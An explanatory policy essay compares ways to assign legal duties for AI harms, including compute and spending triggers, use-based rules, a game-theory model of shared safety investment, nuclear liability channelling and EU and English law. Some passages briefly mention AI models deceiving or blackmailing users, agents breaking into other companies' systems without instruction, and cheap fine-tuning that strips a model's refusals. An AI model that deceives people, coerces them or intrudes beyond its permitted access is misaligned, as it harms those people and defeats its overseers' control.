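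Training compute is only an indirect measure of danger. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) that compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for its risk. Caputo points out that when larger training runs drove most of the progress, regulators could roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the resources used to train it.

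Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it uses more computing after training to work out its answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold.

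A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be well behind the frontier. She proposes that a federal agency write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

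Another problem is deciding which computing counts as training. Suppose a developer's final run uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations, after failed attempts that used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and it spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on generating artificial training data. With everything included, the total is

8 × 10²⁵ + 1.5 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.15 × 10²⁶,

which is over the line. Without the artificial data it is 9.5 × 10²⁵, which is under. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could settle such questions, but that different states would settle them differently and developers would arrange their training to stay below the line. A model that keeps learning while customers use it would be harder still, because nearly all of its computing might count as training.

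A law could instead cover any model with a specific dangerous property, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for that ability. Experts also disagree about how to measure some worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and these may appear during training, before anyone has run a test. This is a good objection to making the whole law depend on test results, but it has less force if the law separately requires the tests.

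The most persuasive argument for attaching duties to the company is that some risks do not come from a model's properties. An employee might sabotage the developer's security systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such people. A developer might also have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks secret information about pathogens, and a weaker model that has this information. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two might not be safe if staff connected them.

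Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject use as the main trigger for duties covering frontier risks. Users can rarely detect that a model has learned in training to deceive people, and it makes little sense to have users prevent a model from blackmailing them. Lawmakers also cannot list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

Their example of the cost is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking or healthcare. It defined these decisions so broadly that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

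### The $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

The trigger determines who has duties but not what the duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open, with options ranging from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. One advantage of their approach is that nobody has to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer could report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its systems, and report big decisions in between. This would suit internal models, which often have no numbered releases.

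Some supporters of placing duties on the company compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial companies as whole organizations, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines individually, because a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures.

The argument for regulating the company is stronger for hosted models, which depend every day on the developer's monitoring and security, than for open-weight models after release. Once the weights are published, the developer's later actions don't change them, although other people can alter their own copies.

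*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, considers company-based triggers "generally undesirable" if they use generic measures of size. A threshold based on the number of employees could leave out OpenAI and Anthropic but include a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger largely avoids this problem because it counts only spending on AI research. The report also objects that small developers can make influential and risky models, and this objection does apply to their trigger.

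They also recommend asking when a company will know that a law covers it, how easily anyone can measure the relevant quantity, and whether outsiders can check the answer. If a company alone decides whether it is covered, many may simply decide that they are not. The last row of the table applies the same questions to research spending:

| Possible trigger | When the developer knows | Main difficulty in measuring it | Whether outsiders can check |
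|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | What counts as training | Partly, through data centres |
| Capability test results | After training | Which tests to trust | Yes, with access to the model |
| Number of users | After release | Copies of open-weight models | Partly, through hosts and platforms |
| Yearly research spending | When it sets its budget | What counts as AI research | Yes, if the authority can demand the accounts |

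Research spending is fairly easy to check for a domestic company, but it may be the hardest of the four to check for a foreign developer whose accounts the authority cannot inspect.

### The best case for regulating use

The same model can draft a letter about hospital parking and summarise a patient's allergies. Only the summary needs a clinical test, and a use-based rule can require the test only for that use. The developer is then free to experiment, and the office that writes parking letters has no extra paperwork.

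A use-based rule also applies no matter who made the model. Suppose the hospital group in D replaces an expensive American model with a free one from an unknown developer. The group would still have to compare a sample of summaries with the full records, regardless of how much compute the developer had used, where it was based, or whether somebody had renamed the model. The health inspectors in D could enforce the rule without help from any other country.

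Many of the necessary regulators already exist. According to Teichmann, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission holds employers responsible for discriminatory hiring by AI. Britain also relies mainly on its industry regulators. Maldonado would leave discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data to separate laws, because those harms depend on how people use a system.

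*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to identify where the past decade of AI policy still applies and where general-purpose AI needs something new. For the medical summaries, much of the older approach still seems right. A hospital should test a tool for its intended task, as it would have tested a program that only read X-rays.

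Most of the trouble with the Texas bill came from its definition of a decision, so the bill is not strong evidence against use-based rules in general. A rule about checking medical summaries, for example, would not affect job advertisements. Lawmakers cannot foresee every use, but they can often wait for a new one to appear before writing a rule, provided the early mistakes are small. Waiting is irresponsible if the first mistake could kill thousands of people.

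Use-based rules also do little about the break-ins, because the person in E ignores the law. When the same fault affects hospitals, banks and schools, each regulator may see only its own part of the problem. According to Teichmann, the British government accepted in its 2023 AI policy paper that no single regulator was likely to cover foundation models directly.

The case for regulating use is strong for accidents in a known setting run by a lawful organisation, but weak for deliberate misuse and for dangers that arise before anyone uses the model.

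### Three tests of the company trigger

Suppose the developer in A spends $400 million a year on research. It trains its model partly on the outputs of larger companies' models, and the model finds software flaws about as well as the leading models did six months earlier. The developer then publishes the weights. It has no duties under the $1 billion trigger, although its model may be more useful to a criminal than a closed model from a much larger company.

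This could easily happen. The California experts cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model, and Maldonado lists several ways to derive a capable model cheaply from an existing one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier, company-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say they do not have "any very good answer" for those developers. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

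A lower spending limit would cover this developer but also many harmless ones, and the next developer might spend even less. It might be better to add a second trigger, under which any developer planning to publish a model above a modest compute line would have to run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Only a bad result would bring heavier duties. This is close to the California experts' view that compute works best as an easy first filter. Because the tests would be compulsory, a developer could not avoid the heavier duties by refusing to run them.

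Now suppose a large group divides its AI research among four subsidiaries that each spend $400 million. The total is

4 × $400 million = $1.6 billion,

but no subsidiary reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks. Banking law looks for common control, labour law can treat related companies as one employer, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner. So few companies work at the frontier that an artificial split would be obvious.

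This reply is convincing for subsidiaries with one owner. The sample law mentions only an "individual or entity", so lawmakers should add affiliates to the definition so that courts don't have to decide whether they are covered. Joint ventures are harder because if two developers each own half of a company that trains models for both, it may be unclear whose spending to count.

Adding up a group's spending also does not determine which of its companies must do the work. The joint venture that nominally ran the Buncefield oil depot had no employees, and a group could similarly give the duty to a subsidiary with no engineers. The law should require the group to name a company that has the staff to do the tests and the authority to stop a release.

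The harmful fine-tuner is the clearest of the three cases that a company-based trigger misses. The House committee chairs estimated that training away most of a Z.AI model's refusals cost $4,400, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold is more than 200,000 times higher. A model-based trigger can have the same weakness, as the EU's one-third threshold does. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the final version of SB 1047 covered fine-tuned versions of the largest models only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That dollar threshold is over 2,000 times the estimated cost of removing the refusals.

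If the harm is accidental, a use-based rule fills the gap. The firm in B sells its tool for use on wards, so a health regulator can require it to test the tool however little it spends. If the harm is deliberate, the duty has to fall on the original developer before it publishes the model. A company-based law could include such a duty, but only for developers above the spending limit. If the developer spent less than that and the fine-tuner was malicious, the law would cover neither of them.

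### How one company's duty changes another's behaviour

A duty on the firm in B may also lead the developer in A to do less about safety, because it knows the firm must make the product safe. Benjamin Laufer, one of the researchers who studied this problem, compares it in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their own checks.

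*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, PNAS, 2026) examines this question with game theory, the mathematics of how parties respond to one another's choices. In the game, a regulator first announces minimum safety levels, a developer then works on a general-purpose model, and finally a specialist adapts the model to one field. If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

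The simplest version, in which safety is the product's only quality, comes from an earlier draft, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), also called *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The developer brings safety up to a level *b*₀ at a cost of *c*₀*b*₀². The specialist raises it to *b*₁ at a cost of *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)². Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, so it earns revenue of *rb*₁, which the two companies share. If the shares are equal, their profits are

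developer: *rb*₁/2 − *c*₀*b*₀²

specialist: *rb*₁/2 − *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

As an illustration, let *r* = 4 and let both *c*₀ and *c*₁ be 1. These numbers do not describe any real company.

The specialist's choice comes last but is the easiest to work out first. Each extra unit of safety brings it 2 in revenue, and the cost of adding more reaches that rate when it has added 1. It therefore always adds 1 if no rule requires more. The developer can predict this, so it expects a profit of

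2(*b*₀ + 1) − *b*₀²,

which is highest at *b*₀ = 1. The final level of safety is 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 1.6. Safety would fall from 2 to 1.6, because the developer could now skip safety work entirely. Without the rule, the specialist would then stop at 1, but the law makes it continue to 1.6. The specialist still earns 3.2 − 1.6² = 0.64, so it stays in business. The developer earns 3.2 without spending anything, up from 3 before.

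Other rules give different results:

| Minimum level required | Developer's level, *b*₀ | Final safety, *b*₁ | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 from the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.2 from the specialist | 0.10 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.1 from the developer | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.2 |
| 1.1 from the developer and 2.2 from the specialist | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

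When the law sets minimum levels for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation. A promise alone could not achieve this, because once the developer had done its extra work, the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise and adding only 1. The developer would expect this and do less from the start. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because it makes the promise reliable.

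A strict rule on one company can produce the same safety as a rule on both, as the row requiring 2.2 from the specialist alone shows. The developer does just enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit. A real specialist in that position would probably leave the market. In this example, safety falls only when the specialist's minimum is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by doing its usual work, so nothing changes.

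### How far the result applies

The PNAS version adds performance as a second quality alongside safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will reduce safety if costs take this general form, both companies would invest in both qualities without the rule, and work on one quality does not make the other too expensive. A rule on the developer alone never reduces safety.

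However, when the two companies could negotiate their shares of the revenue, only a narrow range of rules reduced safety, and the reductions were modest. A wider range of rules left both companies better off. The 2025 draft gives the example of a rule that lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

They also had few real AI cases to compare with the theory. One of their parallels is Amazon, which hires other firms to make its deliveries. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving these firms and the pressure Amazon's policies put on them, but Amazon denies liability, saying the contractor is responsible. This is consistent with the theory, but we can't tell from it whether Amazon would have been more careful if the contractors had fewer duties.

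The game treats safety as a single number, so a unit of the developer's work is as good as a unit of the specialist's. In the running example, that is reasonable for dropped details, since either the developer or the firm in B could test for them. This assumption fails for dangerous material in the original training data, which the firm cannot remove however carefully it checks its summaries. Where the two companies do different jobs, the developer has less opportunity to leave its work to the specialist, but any gap it leaves is harder to fill.

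The game also assumes perfect enforcement, in which the regulator can measure the final level of safety and the specialist never falls short of the minimum. Real inspectors often have to judge from documents, which can be nearly useless, as the safety file at Grenfell was. If the developer reduced its work and the specialist only pretended to make up the difference, safety would fall further than it does in the game.

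Finally, the game does not include misuse. The specialist can raise safety or leave it unchanged but cannot lower it, and nobody else can alter the product. The game therefore does not cover the person in E, or a well-meaning firm whose fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's refusals. It also does not help in choosing a rule against break-ins.

The analysis by Laufer and colleagues also includes only one developer. They expect that competition between developers could reduce the problem, because specialists would prefer to buy from one that had already done its share. A hospital supplier that can choose among several hosted models may have that option, if the developers publish enough for it to compare them.

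Open-weight models also differ because a developer that gives its model away receives no share of the revenue of the firm in B. In the game, such a developer would do no safety work even without regulation, so a weak rule on the firm could not make this worse. Requiring a minimum level of safety work from the developer would lead it to stop publishing, because it would have costs and no income. Real developers also publish models for their reputation or to sell other services, so many would probably accept a cheap duty, such as a short set of tests. But the game supports the worry that an expensive duty would reduce the number of open models.

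For hosted models, the result is a reason for caution about relying on use-based rules alone. If D required medical summaries only to be about as accurate as they already are, and put the whole duty on the firm in B, the developer might stop testing its model on long documents. D could reduce this risk by setting a standard clearly above current practice, or by also requiring the developer to run those tests and give the firm the results.

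## Should one party answer for the whole chain, or several at once?

After an accident at a nuclear power station, victims can generally claim compensation only from the company that operates it, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the leak. Lawyers call this channelling. Australian work safety law does almost the opposite by giving the same duty to every business with some control over a danger. A country could adopt both rules for AI, since the first covers compensation after an accident and the second covers prevention. But channelling could weaken the safety duty, because a company that nobody can sue has less reason to be careful.

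### Channelling in nuclear law

Many western European countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960. The amended treaty, published as the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2021), makes the operator liable whether or not it was at fault. Victims only have to prove that an incident at the plant, or material from it, caused the damage. They can claim from the operator or, if national law allows, directly from its insurer. Each country must set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million per incident, and the operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee.

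A public authority designates the operator in advance and the courts must accept its choice, which avoids a dispute like the one over Buncefield.

The treaty's official commentary, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), gives two main reasons for channelling. One is that insurers can offer only limited cover for nuclear accidents, and that cover goes further if only the operator needs a policy. The other is that victims avoid long lawsuits over which of the many companies involved was to blame.

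The convention also covers nuclear material that leaves the plant. During transport between two plants, the sender is liable until the receiving operator takes over. If material is stolen, lost or abandoned, the operator that last had it normally remains liable. When material arrives from a country outside the treaty, the operator that agreed to receive it is liable for the journey, because the commentary considers it "vital for victims" that somebody within the treaty countries is always liable.

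Most countries limit how much the operator has to pay, although the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear liability* lists Germany, Switzerland and Japan as exceptions. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets the limit at the maximum insurance available to the industry. As *Catastrophic Liability* points out, the limit does not reduce the damage an accident could cause. If the damage exceeded the limit, victims would have to hope that the government paid the rest.

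### The cost of protecting suppliers

A nuclear operator that has paid for damage normally cannot recover the money from a careless supplier, so a valve maker could contribute to a disaster and owe nothing. The operator can recover the money only if a contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage.

The valve maker still has some reason to be careful, because it could lose customers. The operator also has a strong reason to inspect the valves, and nuclear regulators require it to have the expertise to do so. But this protection is only as good as the operator's inspections. The law journal article *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* asks whether the rule is sustainable, or whether nuclear architects and engineers should be liable too.

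The law on oil spills avoids part of this problem. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a tanker's registered owner is liable for pollution without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must have insurance unless the cargo is small. Victims cannot normally sue the crew, the charterer or the ship's manager, so they have one obvious defendant. The convention preserves the owner's right to recover the money from others who were at fault, such as a careless repair yard. A separate international fund, paid for by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, compensates victims when the owner's payment is not enough.

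### Shared duties in Australia and Britain

Suppose a labour-hire company sends a worker to drive a forklift in a warehouse. The Queensland Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, which follows Australia's national model law, requires both the labour-hire company and the warehouse operator to protect the worker so far as is reasonably practicable. The warehouse operator can separate forklifts from pedestrians. The labour-hire company can check that the worker knows how to drive a forklift, visit the warehouse, and withdraw the worker if the site is unsafe.

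Each company must do its part to the extent that it has "the capacity to influence and control the matter". Neither is excused by the other having the same duty. They also cannot avoid the duty by contract. If an agreement claims to remove a company's control, the Act still counts the control the company would have had without it, and a contract term that purports to transfer the duty is invalid, according to Safe Work Australia's *Principles that apply to work health and safety duties*. The companies may still divide the work sensibly. For example, one can train the driver as long as the other makes sure the training happens.

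They must also consult, cooperate and coordinate with each other. Safe Work Australia's *Duty to consult, cooperate and coordinate with other duty holders* (2023) advises them to start while planning the work or negotiating the contract, and to agree who will control each risk, how, and by when. This addresses the weakness of shared duties, which is that everyone may assume somebody else is doing the work, as the firms at Grenfell did.

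Under the Act, a company must first consider how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the company knows or ought to know, and what precautions are available. It may consider whether a precaution costs too much only after these, including whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". This standard is flexible, but a company cannot work out from it in advance exactly how many tests to run.

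Britain has a similar duty in section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Employers must run their businesses so that people who don't work for them are not exposed to risks, again so far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1996 case, a contractor's employee was badly burned while repairing a tank at Associated Octel's chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction because the repair was part of its business, even though another company was doing the work.

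Section 3 also protects patients. In 2015 a court fined the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust £500,000 over four deaths. One of the four was a woman whom staff had given penicillin despite her known allergy. But a breach of section 3 does not itself entitle anyone to compensation, so an injured patient needs another legal basis for a claim. The Queensland Act is similar in this respect.

### Channelling liability to AI developers

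Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that only the developers of frontier models should be liable to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in nuclear law, the developer would be liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and would have to buy insurance.

A limit might seem to encourage carelessness, but Trout replies that a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. Without insurance, its own expected loss is

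0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year.

If the law made it insure up to $200 billion, a premium that just covered the expected claims would be

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year.

The limit is well below the possible damage, but the developer would face four times the cost. It would also pay every year, not just after a disaster. This matters because, as Trout argues, the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risks.

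Trout also expects insurers to act somewhat like regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sends specialist engineers to inspect power stations and advises their operators. Another industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once told a power company's board and the government that managers had ignored its warnings, and two top executives lost their jobs as a result. An AI insurer with similar expertise could probably learn more than a small public agency, but it would first have to find a way to estimate the risk of events that have never happened.

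Trout's proposal also reverses the nuclear model by channeling liability to the developer. Nuclear law channels it to the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it, and a developer that sells a model to a hospital is more like the designer. Trout argues that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, and that developers know more about the models than their customers do. This is convincing when a hosted agent breaks into computers without being instructed to, but less so when a hospital never checked the model's summaries.

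Deciding when the rule applies would also be hard. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance. A damaged reactor is easy to identify, but a computer break-in may leave no evidence of which model helped. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Under channelling, victims would know which company in the chain to sue only once they knew which model caused the harm.

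Exclusive liability would also protect careless companies further down the chain. In the running example, the firm in B could weaken the model's refusals by accident and pay nothing for a resulting catastrophe. A developer's contracts could let it recover what it paid from API customers, but it has no contract with people who download its weights.

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that nuclear operators with poor security are liable for what others do with their material, and that AI companies should similarly answer for misuse of their systems. The Paris Convention goes further and holds operators liable for stolen or abandoned material even if their security was good. Under such a rule, a developer that published its model's weights would have to insure against everything the person in E might do with a copy. An insurer could inspect the model before publication but could not monitor the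 copies, so it might charge a great deal or refuse to insure the model. That would be good if the model were very dangerous, but bad if the model were useful and insurers were merely unsure about it.

van der Merwe and his co-authors would choose regulation over liability if they had to choose, and Trout accepts that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. So even a country that channelled liability to developers would still need preventive duties.

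### A shared duty along the AI value chain

If country D had a law like Queensland's and could enforce it abroad, the developer in A, the firm in B and the hospital group in D would each have to check for missing details, even if the others were also checking. The platform in C would have to act on reports of the fault.

The hospital could not excuse itself by pointing to the firm's tests, and the firm could not use its terms of sale to make the hospital responsible for everything. Queensland's law also applies to businesses that do not operate for profit, so giving a model away would not by itself remove the duty. (Volunteer groups with no employees are exempt.)

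The test of influence and control works less well for open-weight models. The law can disregard a contract in which a company disclaims control, but publishing the weights actually removes that control, so the duty has to cover the decision to publish.

Consultation is also difficult because the developer in A and the hospital do not deal with each other the way the warehouse and the labour-hire company do. Public warnings and an address for fault reports would help, but that is much less than agreeing who will control each risk.

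New South Wales has extended its work safety law to AI. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of algorithms, AI, automation or online platforms does not put workers at risk. The law firm Ashurst reports that the bill passed on 12 February 2026. Another firm, Holding Redlich, says that the new duties would start on a later date set by the government, and that a business will be responsible even when an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work.

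The new duty would cover a hospital AI system that gave nurses dangerously long shifts. It mentions only workers, so patients would depend on the older general duty to protect other people. The new duty also falls on the business that uses the system, and does little to make a foreign developer share the work.

### Several defendants under EU product law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and caused the injury. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

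If country D is in the EU, the patient who received penicillin could claim from the firm in B as the manufacturer of the summary tool. The developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component. Because the firm is outside the EU, the patient could claim instead from its importer or authorised representative, if it has one. A representative might then have to pay compensation as well as keep documents.

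When several companies are liable for the same injury, their liability is joint and several, so the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards €100,000 and considers the firm 70% responsible and the developer 30%. If the firm is bankrupt, the developer has to pay all €100,000, not just €30,000. This protects the patient and gives the developer of a hosted model a reason to choose its customers carefully, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who uses it.

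However, that developer may not be liable. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects and the original developer is not, so the firm in B could have to pay for a fault that began in A. The exclusion makes sense for a volunteer who publishes a small program, but it is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services.

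The directive gives compensation only to individuals and does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. It would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people and businesses bring negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

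Several members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules after the 2026 testing incidents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

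The critics are right that the AI Act does not compensate a company whose systems an agent has damaged. But reviving the old proposal unchanged might not help much. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and an internal research model would probably not be one. A claimant would also have had to show that the company running the agent had breached a duty of care, which could be hard without a clear duty to contain dangerous tests.

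### How English law might treat an injured patient

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos, published a statement in July 2026 on how existing law might apply to accidental harm caused by AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It is not binding, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that courts have often cited the group's earlier work.

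A hospital has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it remains liable when it has someone else provide part of their care. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), an NHS trust cannot escape a claim by blaming the developer of a diagnostic tool. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps itself. It could then ask the developer to contribute, so its position is closer to a shipowner's than to a nuclear operator's.

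Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes another patient, whose doctor reasonably relied on an AI tool that was wrong. The defendant would argue that the claim should fail because nobody had breached a duty. This can be compatible with the trust's liability for a faulty tool, because a non-delegable duty is normally a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. The trust should therefore have to pay if the toolmaker was careless, but the patient may get nothing if nobody was.

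In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith warn that courts would probably find clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, has given a similar warning and wants the law to treat AI as a product, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI built into a scanner but not a chatbot supplied as software. The Law Commission is reviewing this.

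The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe the patient anything, because it may not have been able to foresee the particular use. The firm in B would then be in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". The hospital could demand money from the firm, but the firm has no contract with the developer in A and might have no claim against it.

The statement also suggests that issuing safety updates may make a company more likely to owe a duty of care. That could discourage updates, though A&O Shearman replies that failing to issue them could make both an injury and a finding of negligence more likely.

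For the break-ins, the taskforce considers it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for releasing a dangerous model without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife maker. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of a model could do far more damage.

### What each approach gives the patient

The table applies these approaches to the missed penicillin allergy. Trout's proposal would not cover such a small accident, so the first row imagines a broader version:

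| Approach | Whom the patient can claim from | What the patient must prove | Who has most reason to act beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel liability to the developer | The developer or its insurer | The model caused the injury | The developer |
| Channel liability to the hospital | The hospital or its insurer | The summary caused the injury | The hospital |
| Shared duty, as in Queensland | Nobody under the duty itself | Nothing, but needs another basis for a claim | Everyone, within their powers |
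| EU product liability | The firm in B, and perhaps the developer | The tool was defective and caused the injury | The firm in B |
| English law, as the taskforce describes it | The hospital, and perhaps the firm in B | Somebody was careless and this caused the injury | The hospital and the firm in B |

A patient's simplest claim is against the hospital. The hospital is in the same country, knows what happened on the ward and normally has insurance or government backing. Making it pay without proof of carelessness would also help patients whose doctors reasonably trusted a faulty tool.

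But the hospital should be able to recover the money from a supplier that was at fault, as a shipowner can. A village surgery could not judge a model the way a nuclear operator judges a valve, so protecting its suppliers from such claims would leave nobody with both the expertise and a financial reason to look for faults. The game by Laufer and colleagues also suggests that putting a weak rule on only one company is risky.

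Even a right to recover money might not apply against a developer that gave its model away. In the running example, the hospital could recover from the six-person firm in B until its money ran out, and the developer might owe nothing under either EU or English law. A shared duty would still require the developer to test the model before publishing it, even if no one could later make the developer pay.
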